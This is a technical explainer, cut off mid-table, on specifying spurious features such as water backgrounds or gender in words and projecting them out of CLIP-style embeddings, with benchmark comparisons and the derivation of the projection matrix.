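# Using natural language to specify and remove spurious directions in vision-language embeddings

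## How image-text models classify pictures and how shortcuts enter

A vision-language embedding model consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. They turn pictures and phrases into embeddings, which are vectors of several hundred numbers. Both encoders map into the same space, called the joint embedding space, so that the embedding of a dog photograph is close to that of the phrase "a photo of a dog". The best-known such model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

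Pictures and phrases share an embedding space, so a user can name a visual feature in words, compute a direction from the phrase and try to remove that direction from the embeddings. Researchers developed such methods because CLIP often relies on the wrong part of the picture. It may call a bird a waterbird because there is water behind it, and then fail on a duck in a meadow. Retraining on balanced data would require labelled pictures and a lot of computing, while writing the phrase "water background" requires neither. Whether removing the direction works depends first on how the model learned to connect words with pictures.

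### Contrastive training and the zero-shot rule

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the public internet. To make the data broad, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. They first trained a network to predict each caption word for word, but this was slow because people write very different things beside similar pictures. They then switched to the easier task of matching a batch of texts to a batch of images.

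Each training step takes N pairs, with N = 32,768. The encoders produce one vector per image and one per text, a learned linear map carries each vector into the joint space, and the model computes the cosine similarity of all N² possible pairings:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For image i, with embedding uᵢ and text embeddings v₁ to v_N, the loss is

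−log [ exp(s·cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s·cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)) ]

where s is a scale that the model learns, up to a cap of 100. A second term treats each text the same way against all the images, and training minimises the average of the two. This is contrastive training: it pulls the N true pairs together and pushes the N² − N false ones apart.

The trained model can then sort pictures into classes it was not explicitly trained to predict. The user puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a [class name]", and the text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding. The classifier picks the class whose prompt embedding has the largest cosine similarity to the image embedding. It is called zero-shot because it needs no examples from the task. Its weights are the text embeddings, so editing them changes the classifier.

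A toy example in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) shows how the rule can misclassify a picture. The embedding space has two axes. The first runs from land (negative) to water (positive), and the second from waterbird (negative) to landbird (positive). A picture of a landbird over water has the embedding (0.7, 0.3). The prompt embeddings are (0.4, −0.6) for "waterbird" and (−0.4, 0.6) for "landbird". The picture's dot product with "waterbird" is 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10, and with "landbird" it is −0.10. Dividing by the vectors' lengths gives cosines of about 0.18 and −0.18, so the classifier wrongly answers "waterbird".

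The bird contributed 0.18 toward the right answer, but the background contributed 0.28 toward the wrong one. That 0.28 is the water component of the image embedding (0.7) times the water component of the class prompt's embedding (0.4). If either factor were zero, the answer would be correct. A repair can therefore change the image embedding or the text embedding, and methods in this field differ in which one they change.

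### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Water in a bird picture is a spurious attribute, meaning a feature that correlates with the class in the data but does not define it. It becomes a shortcut when a model uses it to make predictions. A model may ignore the correlation, so not every spurious attribute becomes a shortcut.

Average accuracy can hide shortcuts. If 95% of the waterbirds in a collection are on water, a classifier that relies only on the water gets 95% of them right. Researchers therefore group the test pictures by class and spurious attribute, so that landbirds on water, for example, form one group. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, and a large gap is the usual sign of a shortcut.

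### The test sets

The standard case is Waterbirds, in which a classifier must tell landbirds from waterbirds in pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) lists 1,057 training pictures in the larger waterbird group and 56 in the smaller. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and gender is the spurious attribute. The training set has 22,880 pictures of blond women and 1,387 of blond men. The test set has 19,962 pictures, but its smallest group has only 180, so a single picture changes the accuracy on that group by more than half a percentage point. A zero-shot classifier isn't trained on either dataset, so any shortcut it shows on these tests comes from the web data it was trained on.

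Recent work, including *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026), uses three other datasets, including BAR and BFFHQ. In BAR, the task is to classify pictures into six human actions, each of which mostly occurs in one typical place. In BFFHQ, the task is to classify faces as young or old, with gender as the shortcut. Both come in versions with different shares of training pictures that break the correlation, either 1% or 5% for BAR and between 0.5% and 5% for BFFHQ.

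UrbanCars has two shortcuts. The classifier must tell city cars from country cars, but the background and an added object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, both tend to match the class. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the object matches with a probability of 0.95, and the validation and test sets hold 1,000 pictures each. Because the pictures are composites, a researcher can swap the background or remove the object without changing the car. Mertia and colleagues report worst-group accuracy separately for pictures where the background doesn't match the class, where the object doesn't, and where neither does. The last case is the hardest because a classifier that no longer uses one shortcut may still rely on the other.

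FairFace serves to test image search. It contains faces with labels for gender, race and age, and the question is which faces come up first for a query that mentions none of these. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, used ten queries of the form "a photo of a [concept] person", with concepts such as "smart" or "evil". They scored the results with MaxSkew:

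MaxSkew@k = maxₐ log [ rₐ,ₖ / (1/|A|) ]

Here rₐ,ₖ is the share of the top k results with attribute value a, and |A| is the number of possible values. An even mix scores 0. Unmodified CLIP scored 0.206 for gender at k = 1,000, which corresponds to roughly 61% of the results showing one gender.

### How a class name picks up its surroundings

The contrastive loss does not separate an object from its setting. The model has to match each image to the right caption among 32,768, and any regularity that helps will lower the loss. If captions with the word "duck" mostly accompany pictures with water, then water is good evidence for "duck", and the image encoder can lower the loss by representing it. The text encoder likewise has to place "duck" close to pictures that contain ponds, and the easiest way is to include some pond features in the word's embedding.

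Text embeddings can be checked for spurious associations without any images. Chuang and colleagues compared class prompts with prompts that describe only the background. The landbird prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with land and 0.66 with water, while the waterbird prompt had 0.65 with land and 0.70 with water. Some of this similarity may come from shared wording, such as "land" in "landbird" and "land background", which weakens the evidence. The hair-colour prompts don't have this problem, and the blond prompt still scored higher with "female" (0.85) than with "male" (0.77). An association in the text embeddings does not prove that it causes the classifier's errors, because those also depend on how much of the attribute the image embeddings carry.

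In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) measured which parts of a picture CLIP relies on. Their method sorts the picture's patches into clusters, blocks the encoder's attention to one cluster at a time and records how far the similarity to the label drops. They count an error as background-driven when the regions that matter lie mostly outside the object. By this measure, the background accounted for 9.1% of a mid-sized CLIP's errors on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They then used an image editor to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 new settings each. Accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, and the background's share of the errors rose to 15.6%. Making the object smaller roughly doubled that share.

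The image encoder does use backgrounds, but most of the errors had other causes, chiefly confusion between similar classes such as two species of ape. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds is not enough to show a shortcut. An earlier benchmark, CounterAnimals, had sorted animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set with unusual backgrounds. CLIP got 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set wrong, but the background's share of the errors was nearly the same in both, at 6.23% and 7.26%. Waterbirds is less open to this objection because its birds are pasted onto backgrounds, which makes the background the main difference between two groups of one class. The objection applies more to CelebA, where blond men may differ from blond women in hair length and shade as well as in gender.

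### The encoders in use in 2026

OpenAI's original models are still in use alongside several families of successors. The eighteen variants that Agarwal and colleagues compared include models trained on the open collections LAION-2B and DataComp-1B, others trained on data selected by a filtering network, and Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which score each image-text pairing separately instead of against the rest of the batch. In October 2026 Mertia and colleagues still used a large CLIP model as their main encoder. They repeated their tests on SigLIP and on DINOv3, an image encoder with no text side, to which text-based methods cannot apply. Image-text models mostly serve as components of larger systems. They supply fixed features to small classifiers, rank pictures in search, and encode images for many language models that accept them. The image generator Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text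 encoder to process prompts. Image-text models also select training data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that OpenAI's CLIP filtered the two billion pairs of LAION-2B, so associations in the original model may have shaped what its successors learned from.

### Baselines that do not agree

Even before any correction, the same encoder's scores on the same test set differ noticeably between papers. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent, worst group first and average second. ViT-L/14 is a large CLIP model that cuts pictures into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. ResNet-50 is a smaller CLIP model with an older design.

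| Source | Encoder | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 45.3 / 84.4 | 72.8 / 87.6 |
| Adila and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 27.3 / 88.7 | 74.3 / 80.6 |
| Zhang and Ré | ViT-L/14 | 25.7 / 87.3 | 62.1 / 71.9 |
| Mertia and colleagues | ViT-L/14, larger input pictures | 39.6 / 86.2 | – |
| Chuang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 39.6 / 77.3 | 75.9 / 82.3 |
| Zhang and Ré | ResNet-50 | 36.6 / 92.2 | 74.0 / 81.9 |

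The first two rows are 18 points apart on the worst group of Waterbirds. Chuang and colleagues used the prompt "This is a picture of a landbird.", while Adila and colleagues used just "a landbird". The weights may also differ, because Adila and colleagues loaded their model through open-clip, a software library that offers several sets of weights for the same architecture. The test split probably doesn't explain the gap, since Adila and colleagues used the default test set of 5,794 pictures, and Chuang and colleagues followed the set-up of Zhang and Ré, who kept the standard splits.

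In the third row, Zhang and Ré used OpenAI's weights and the same sentence template as Chuang and colleagues but got 25.7%, almost 20 points lower. They had chosen that template because it gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Much of the difference must come from something less visible than the prompt, perhaps how each team prepared the pictures or the exact file of weights.

Zhang and Ré probably average accuracy on Waterbirds differently from Chuang and colleagues. The worst group has 642 pictures, according to Adila and colleagues. If Zhang and Ré's 92.2% for ResNet-50 were a plain average over the test set, the model would have had to classify about 99% of all the other pictures correctly. The same calculation with Chuang and colleagues' figures for the same encoder gives 82%. The likely difference is that one average weights each group by its share of the training set,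 where the rare combinations make up only about 5% of each class, and the other does not.

Differences of this size can obscure the effect of a method. A correction that brings worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 50% is a gain of 5 points over the first baseline in the table and 24 over the third. The only fair comparison is with a baseline that the same team ran in the same set-up. Even results within a single table may not allow this comparison. Chuang and colleagues, for example, list their own zero-shot results beneath results for trained methods that they copied from Zhang and Ré.

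## How a phrase becomes a direction in the embedding space

A text-defined direction is a vector computed only from text embeddings and meant to represent an attribute, such as gender or a water background. Researchers build these vectors in several ways, which differ in how much information they capture besides the attribute. To use them, researchers must also assume that an attribute has the same direction for every class in the joint embedding space, and that image embeddings vary along the direction found in text.

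### From prompts to vectors

The simplest direction is the embedding of a single prompt, such as "This is a water background." For Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues used eight such prompts, four for land (land background, forest, mountain, wood) and four for water (water background, ocean, beach, port). Their embeddings span an attribute subspace of up to eight dimensions.

Using a prompt's embedding as a direction works well only if the embedding consists mostly of the attribute the prompt names. This is doubtful because all text embeddings have a lot in common. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) embedded 5,000 captions of everyday photographs with CLIP's text encoder. The average cosine similarity between two captions was 0.51, although most pairs described unrelated scenes.

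Subtracting one prompt's embedding from another's removes what the two prompts share. Suppose an embedding had three axes, for caption format, profession and gender, with "a photo of a male doctor" at (5, 2, 1) and "a photo of a female doctor" at (5, 2, −1). The difference is (0, 0, 2), which lies entirely on the gender axis. Removing the whole plane spanned by the two prompts would also remove the direction (5, 2, 0), which combines format and profession. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only differences. For an attribute with n values, it subtracts the embedding of one value from each of the others, which gives at most n − 1 directions.

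A difference between embeddings still contains the connotations of the words chosen. "Man", "gentleman" and "boy" are all male but suggest different ages and manners. Lian and colleagues have a language model write several versions of each prompt, such as "man doctor" and "masculine doctor". They add up the embeddings for each gender, rescale each sum to length 1, and then subtract one from the other. This partly cancels connotations that vary between the paraphrases, but any connotation they all share remains.

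Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, average over contexts instead. To get a vector for "green", they embed "green" with many objects, average the results and subtract the mean over all colours and objects:

u(green) = meanₒ t(green, o) − mean_c,ₒ t(c, o)

Here t(c, o) is the embedding of the prompt that combines colour c with object o. They call the result an "ideal word", because it need not match the embedding of any actual word. They compared ideal words with embeddings of the generic prompt "image of a [attribute] object" on a collection of shoe pictures. The ideal words identified the right attribute in 19.2% of pictures, compared with 10.3% for the generic prompts.

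With many prompt pairs, a researcher can also look for directions that the pairs' differences share. The differences form the columns of a matrix Z, and a singular value decomposition, Z = UΣVᵀ, finds perpendicular directions (the columns of U) and orders them by how much of the differences' total squared length lies along each. The leading directions should represent the attribute, and the rest should represent noise. Chuang and colleagues analyse their pairs this way, although they weight the directions instead of choosing a cut-off. The leading directions may also capture anything else that changes consistently between the prompts. In the Waterbirds pairs that Chuang and colleagues use, for example, some prompts end in "with land background" and others in "in the ocean", so some differences also reflect the word "background".

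### Measuring bias with text alone

A text-defined direction can also serve as a measuring instrument, as in Chuang and colleagues' comparison of class prompts with attribute prompts. In their full set of cosine similarities, every class prompt leans toward the attribute value that one would expect:

| Class prompt | Male | Female | Land | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hair | 0.83 | 0.78 | – | – |
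| Blond hair | 0.77 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Landbird | – | – | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Waterbird | – | – | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Chuang and colleagues took this tilt as a sign that the classifier uses these attributes to make predictions. But with two classes, the decision depends only on the difference between the class embeddings. If both bird prompts tilted toward water by the same amount, water in a picture would raise both scores equally and leave the prediction unchanged.

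The relevant quantity is the dot product of the class difference, t(waterbird) − t(landbird), with the attribute difference, t(water) − t(land). If all embeddings have length 1, the table gives

(0.70 − 0.65) − (0.66 − 0.75) = 0.14

The same calculation for CelebA, with blond minus dark and female minus male, gives 0.13. This is almost the same tilt as for Waterbirds, but the accuracy gaps reported in the same paper differ. The gap for the large encoder is 39.1 points on Waterbirds and 14.9 on CelebA, and for the smaller encoder it is 37.7 and 6.4. The text measurement correctly predicts the direction of the errors but not their number.

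That also depends on the pictures, including how strongly they indicate the class. In *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the prompt "a photo of a waterbird" lies from each group of Waterbirds pictures, scaling the distance by how widely the group spreads in each direction. Landbirds on water were closer to the prompt than waterbirds on land. This is consistent with the background causing the errors, although the classifier uses cosine similarity, not this distance. Proving it would require changing the background and checking whether the prediction changes, as later tests do.

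Another weakness of cosines between two texts is that CLIP's training loss compares texts only with images. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that the loss doesn't constrain how similar two texts are to each other, even when they are equally similar to an image. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) disputes part of the evidence that this causes trouble in practice. Earlier work had improved comparisons between images by turning an image into a single word-like token, and the 2026 paper attributes the gain to discarding background detail, not to better alignment. Small differences between text cosines, such as 0.65 against 0.70, still deserve caution.

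### Does gender have one direction or many?

Most methods compute one direction for an attribute and apply it to every class. This is correct if embeddings are additive, meaning that the embedding of "male doctor" is a vector for "male" plus a vector for "doctor" plus a constant. Trager and colleagues prove that a set of prompts is additive exactly when the difference between the embeddings of two prompts does not depend on what the prompts share. For example, "male doctor" minus "female doctor" must equal "male nurse" minus "female nurse".

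They also show that additivity holds exactly when the model treats the factors as independent for any given image, so that the odds between "waterbird" and "landbird" are the same whichever background the prompt mentions. This can hold even if ducks and ponds are correlated in the training data, because a picture usually shows both the bird and its background clearly. A weaker condition is enough for classification. If the best-matching bird is the same for every background in the prompt, and the best-matching background is the same for every bird, then replacing the embeddings with their closest additive approximation doesn't change the prediction.

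Real embeddings are fairly close to additive. Trager and colleagues embedded prompts for 245 everyday objects combined with 115 adjectives and measured how far each embedding lay from the additive approximation. The average distance was 0.23, compared with 0.78 between pairs of prompts. For the shoe prompts, the figures were 0.16 and 0.58.

How well the additive model fits depends on whether the figures are squared or plain distances. The paper describes them as squared distances, which would mean the model misses more than half of the variance, because the average squared distance between pairs is twice the variance. But on that reading, the shoe figures for an untrained encoder, 0.10 and 0.14, would make the error larger than the variance. If the figures are plain distances, the model misses only about a sixth of the variance.

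Additivity can also come from shared words alone. Prompts such as "a photo of a red car" and "a photo of a blue house" formed roughly regular shapes even in the untrained encoder, which has random weights, because adding the same word to different sentences shifts the embedding in a similar way whether or not the encoder has learned what the word means. The prompts "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" are a better test because they share no words. They formed a regular pattern in the trained encoder but not in the untrained one. Gender therefore has a roughly constant direction in CLIP's text embeddings, at least for these words.

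In *BendVLM*, Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that one gender direction may not suit every class. For example, the direction from "female nurse" to "male nurse" may differ from the one from "baby girl" to "baby boy". They therefore compute a separate attribute subspace for each query, using the differences between the query and versions of it that mention a gender. They also include general prompts such as "a picture of a man", because directions from only a few prompts are noisy. A single global direction averages out this noise, but also the real differences between classes.

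An experiment by Chuang and colleagues supports the objection. They estimated directions from prompt pairs with class names ("a male celebrity with dark hair" and "a female celebrity with dark hair") and from prompts without them. If embeddings were exactly additive, the class name would cancel and both sets would give the same directions. But worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 74.0% with class names and 57.5% without them, and on CelebA it was 82.2% with them and 52.8% without. The unmodified model scored 75.9% on CelebA, so the prompts without class names made it worse. The two sets also differ in other wording, so class-specific directions may not explain the whole drop.

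### The gap between pictures and text

Even a perfect text direction is of little use if images vary along a different one. The contrastive loss pulls matching images and captions together, but Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's image and text embeddings still occupy separate regions of the joint space. They define the modality gap as the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding. For 5,000 images and their captions, the gap had a length of 0.82, where every embedding has length 1. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports the same separation in SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and Apple's AIMv2.

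Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues argue that each untrained encoder maps its inputs into its own narrow cone and that the contrastive loss keeps the cones apart. When they removed the gap before training a model, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75 during training. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) rejects the cone explanation and finds evidence that the loss can narrow the gap. It attributes the gap to the training data, in which captions contain much less information than pictures.

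Differences between prompts may avoid the problem. *Hide and Seek* (2026) treats each embedding as the centre of its modality plus an offset for the concept, and assumes that the offset is the same for pictures and text:

text: μ_text + v(dog)
image: μ_img + v(dog)

Under this model, a single prompt's embedding contains μ_text, which has nothing to do with the concept. Subtracting one prompt's embedding from another's cancels μ_text and leaves only the difference between the concepts. The centre of the image embeddings, μ_img, still contributes to an image's dot product with that difference, but it adds the same amount for every image. The direction can therefore rank images from more to less "male", although the neutral point need not be at zero.

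That constant can affect classification. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measured the gap in 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, using CLIP and SigLIP. Between 94.4% and 99.9% of its squared length lay along a single direction. They subtracted the images' average position along that direction from every image embedding, which shifts each class's score by a fixed amount. This changed 27% of predictions and lowered average accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%. Class prompts must therefore differ in how far they lie along the gap direction, so subtracting one prompt from another does not always remove the gap completely.

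Trager and colleagues tested whether differences between embeddings carry over from images to text. Their system had to find a picture of a particular item of clothing from a sentence, given five example pictures of the item. They embedded the sentence with a general word such as "shirt" for the item, added the average embedding of the example pictures and subtracted the average embedding of all shirt pictures. The retrieval score, which is 100 when the right picture always comes first, rose from 17.6 for text alone to 37.0. Without the subtraction it reached only 22.1. Adding the difference between image embeddings to the text embedding therefore improved retrieval much more than adding the average of the example pictures alone.

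More direct measurements are less encouraging, as they suggest that the same concept has different directions in images and text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained separate sparse autoencoders on image and text embeddings. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few learned directions, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. For 65 kinds of object, they found the directions that best indicated the object in pictures and in captions. The average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.49, or an angle of roughly 60 degrees. Some of the mismatch could come from the autoencoders, which find somewhat different directions each time they are trained. But directions from two separate runs on the same type of embedding, whether image or text, matched each other better than image directions matched text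 directions.

These results are compatible because deleting a concept requires a much closer match between directions than ranking pictures or shifting embeddings does. A text direction 60 degrees from the direction along which a concept varies in pictures can still rank pictures by that concept or push an embedding roughly the right way. But if the cosine between the two directions is 0.49, deleting the text direction leaves about 87% of the original variation's length. Lee and colleagues studied objects rather than backgrounds or gender, and their text directions did not come from prompts, so the figure for a typical spurious attribute may be better or worse.

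A direction estimated from pictures is also an imperfect reference, because subtracting the average embedding of pictures without water from the average embedding of pictures with water also captures boats, beaches and ducks. Zhou and Gerych (2026) measured this effect in *ConceptBasis* for 256 visual concepts, using SigLIP 2 embeddings that they had passed through a small trained network. The typical overlap between the directions of two concepts was 0.171 with simple averages and 0.111 when they estimated all the concepts jointly, which accounts for concepts that tend to occur together.

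### Phrases that make poor directions

Failures are easiest to see with ambiguous words. Given "a photo of a green house", the image generator Stable Diffusion drew greenhouses. Trager and colleagues got green-coloured houses when they built the prompt from ideal words, because averaging "green" over several objects isolated the colour. Embeddings of idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple" also fit the additive model less well than those of ordinary combinations. Averaging worked for settings such as "on the beach", which combined well with colours and objects, but "underwater" and "in a volcano" gave poor pictures. This matters for shortcuts because many of them are settings.

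Carefully chosen prompts can be ambiguous too. Chuang and colleagues warn that a model may treat "white" and "black" as the colours of a photograph, but their race prompts include both words. In their Waterbirds prompts, "wood" can mean a material as well as a forest, and they count a beach as water although it is also land.

Negation is harder to judge, because these experiments used affirmative descriptions. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that when CLIP compares a caption with a picture, it responds mainly to which words occur and much less to how they fit together, even though the text embeddings contain both kinds of information. The paper tested captions with rearranged words, not negated ones. If negation behaves similarly, "a bird with no water" will match pictures of ponds because it contains "water". The difference between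 "water" and "no water" would then be a real direction in the text embeddings, but it would do little to distinguish pictures with water from pictures without it.

Naming the alternative, such as "land background", is safer. Some attributes, such as a watermark, have no natural opposite. For these, a researcher can subtract the embedding of the plain prompt from the embedding of the same prompt with the attribute added, as Gerych and colleagues do. However, the difference also includes the effect of a longer sentence.

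Other attributes have no ready phrase. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues cite chest X-ray models that detected pneumonia partly from marks specific to each hospital. A user could write "hospital-specific marker", but CLIP would have had few web captions from which to learn what such a mark looks like. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that a few prompts may not fully describe an attribute, and they consider gender easier to describe than backgrounds.

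Even when an attribute has a common name, a description of the embedding in words may not include that name. SpLiCE, a method that rewrites a CLIP embedding as a weighted sum of a few word vectors, can describe a picture of a tiger with "tiger" and give "animal" a weight of zero. Zhou and Gerych tested it on 174 concepts and found that, on average, the vector for a concept's exact name had zero weight in 92.7% of the pictures showing that concept. SpLiCE keeps few words by design, so the information is probably still in the embedding, but under the names of related concepts.

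## Removing a named direction by orthogonal projection

Once a researcher has turned a phrase into a direction, the simplest way to remove the attribute it names is to subtract each embedding's component along that direction. This operation, called orthogonal projection, requires no images or training. Its effect on worst-group accuracy ranges from a gain of more than 30 points to a loss of about 18 points.

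### The origin in word embeddings

The method is older than CLIP. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, which give each word a single vector, and mainly used a set trained on Google News articles. Adding and subtracting these vectors completed sensible analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", but also produced the one in the paper's title.

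To find a gender direction, they subtracted the vectors in ten word pairs, among them "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John". The differences were not parallel, partly because words have several senses ("man" is also a verb), but a single direction g accounted for most of their variance. They then deleted the component along g from each word w that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled the result to length 1:

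w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", kept their gender component. A further step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differed only in gender and were equally close to every neutral word. This erased some real distinctions, such as the verb sense of "grandfather" (as in "to grandfather a regulation"), which "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also offered a softer version, which reduces the gender component by an adjustable amount.

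Chuang and colleagues applied the idea to CLIP's class prompts, with two changes. They projected out the whole embeddings of attribute prompts rather than the differences between them, and they made no exception for prompts that mention the attribute on purpose. *SANER* (2024) objects that the projection therefore erases gender even from "a photo of a female doctor". This does no harm on Waterbirds or CelebA, where the class prompts don't mention the attribute, but it would in an image search for female doctors.

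### Deriving the projection matrix

Let z be the embedding of a class prompt, a vector of d numbers. Let A be a matrix with d rows and m columns, where each column is the embedding of one attribute prompt, such as "This is a water background." The aim is to split z into a weighted sum of the columns, Ac, and a remainder that is perpendicular to all of them. The remainder is perpendicular when its dot product with every column is zero:

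Aᵀ(z − Ac) = 0

Solving for the weights gives c = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz. The remainder is then

z − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz = P₀z, with P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Reading the formula from right to left, Aᵀz lists the dot products of z with the embeddings of the attribute prompts. AᵀA contains the dot products of these embeddings with one another, and its inverse corrects for their overlap, so that what "ocean" and "beach" share is not subtracted twice. Multiplying by A turns the resulting weights into a vector in the embedding space. The identity matrix I leaves z unchanged, so P₀z is z minus this vector, which is the part of z that is a weighted sum of the prompt embeddings. The inverse exists as long as no column of A is a weighted sum of the others. With a single column a of length 1, the formula reduces to z − (a·z)a, which is the word-embedding method before rescaling.

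P₀ depends only on the attribute subspace that the columns span, so adding a near-synonym adds a dimension to that subspace rather than averaging out noise. With both "ocean" and "water background" in the list, the projection deletes the small difference between them as completely as it deletes what they share. A longer list of phrases covers the attribute better but also removes more unrelated information.

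### Projecting one side or both

Chuang and colleagues project only the text embeddings, so the image embeddings still contain the water. For classification this makes no difference, because of two properties of P₀. It is symmetric (P₀ᵀ = P₀), and it is idempotent (P₀P₀ = P₀), meaning that a second projection finds nothing left to delete. For an image embedding x and a prompt embedding z,

x·P₀z = xᵀP₀P₀z = (P₀x)ᵀ(P₀z) = P₀x·P₀z

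Projecting only the prompt embeddings gives the same dot products as projecting both the prompt and image embeddings. In the earlier example of the landbird over water, setting either of the two water components to zero removes the water term from the dot product.

Cosine similarity also divides by the vectors' lengths. Projecting the image as well as the prompts replaces ‖x‖ with the smaller ‖P₀x‖, but this multiplies every class score by the same factor, so the predicted class doesn't change. In image search, the factor varies from image to image, so the ranking can change. Rescaling the projected prompts to length 1 can change predictions too, because some class prompts lose more of their length than others.

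*PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) proposes PRISM-mini, which applies P₀ to both images and prompts. By the identity above, projecting the images cannot improve its classification. If PRISM-mini does better than the method of Chuang and colleagues, the most likely reason is its attribute phrases, which a language model generates. This weakens a conclusion by Lian and colleagues, who counted PRISM-mini among the methods that change both images and text and found those methods fairer than ones that change only the text.

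Applying a matrix M to one embedding gives the score xᵀMz, and applying it to both gives xᵀMᵀMz. These scores are equal for all embeddings only if MᵀM = M, which is true only of orthogonal projections. If M halves the gender component, applying it to one side halves gender's contribution to the score, while applying it to both cuts the contribution to a quarter. If M rotates a plane by 90 degrees, applying it to both sides leaves the score unchanged, but applying it to one side gives two identical embeddings in that plane a similarity of zero. The full version of PRISM learns its matrix from example sentences, and that matrix need not be an orthogonal projection, so it matters which side the method applies it to.

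In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) used projection to remove the main directions along which caption embeddings vary, rather than an attribute that a user had named, from image embeddings inside two multimodal chat models. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture fell from 15.8% to 13.0% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 10.4% to 8.2% in Qwen2.5-VL.

### What projection alone achieves

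The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent before and after projection. Chuang and colleagues wrote their attribute prompts by hand, while Molahasani and colleagues took theirs from a language model.

| Source | Encoder | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 39.6 → 48.1 | 75.9 → 61.4 |
| Chuang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 45.3 → 61.4 (doubtful) | 72.8 → 71.1 |
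| Molahasani and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 38.3 → 62.0 | 75.8 → 70.3 |
| Molahasani and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 36.4 → 69.5 | 72.8 → 82.6 |

The result for Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 is doubtful. In their main results, Chuang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 61.4, an average of 86.4 and a gap of 25.0 for both this setting and CelebA with ResNet-50. A copying error is more likely than a coincidence, and the CelebA entry is probably correct because a second table in the paper repeats it. For Waterbirds, Molahasani and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 45.3 for the same method and model, with the same average of 86.4. But Chuang and colleagues also report 45.3 for the unmodified model, so this figure may be wrong too. The result is too uncertain to support a conclusion, since projection may have raised worst-group accuracy by 16 points or not at all.

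The fall on CelebA is surprising, because gender is easier to put into words than a background. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.5 points while the average rose from 82.3% to 86.4%. The classifier may have become less likely to answer "blond". That would raise the average, because most people in CelebA are not blond, but the classifier would miss more blond men. Projection can cause such a shift because image embeddings share a large component. Any part of that component that lies along a deleted direction adds a constant to each class's score, and deleting the direction removes that constant. Chuang and colleagues attributed the weak results to imprecise directions, so they calibrated the projection with prompt pairs.

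Results for other attributes are just as uneven. *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024) tested projection on CelebA with three attributes in place of gender. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.9% to 73.6% for wearing a hat, stayed at 61.9% for being chubby, and fell from 77.9% to 74.8% for age.

In image search, the effect of projection depends on the encoder. *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) reports the skew of the top 1,000 results on FairFace, where zero means an even mix. With a small CLIP model, projection reduced the gender skew from 0.206 to 0.146 but left the race skew almost unchanged (0.743 before, 0.755 after). With ViT-L/14, it reduced the race skew from 0.768 to 0.605 but raised the gender skew from 0.206 to 0.349, which means the share of results showing one gender rose from roughly 61% to 71%.

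The choice of phrase can determine whether projection helps. In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) removed one vector at a time on Waterbirds, usually one that matched the picture's actual background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Vector removed | CLIP ViT | CLIP ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 36.1 |
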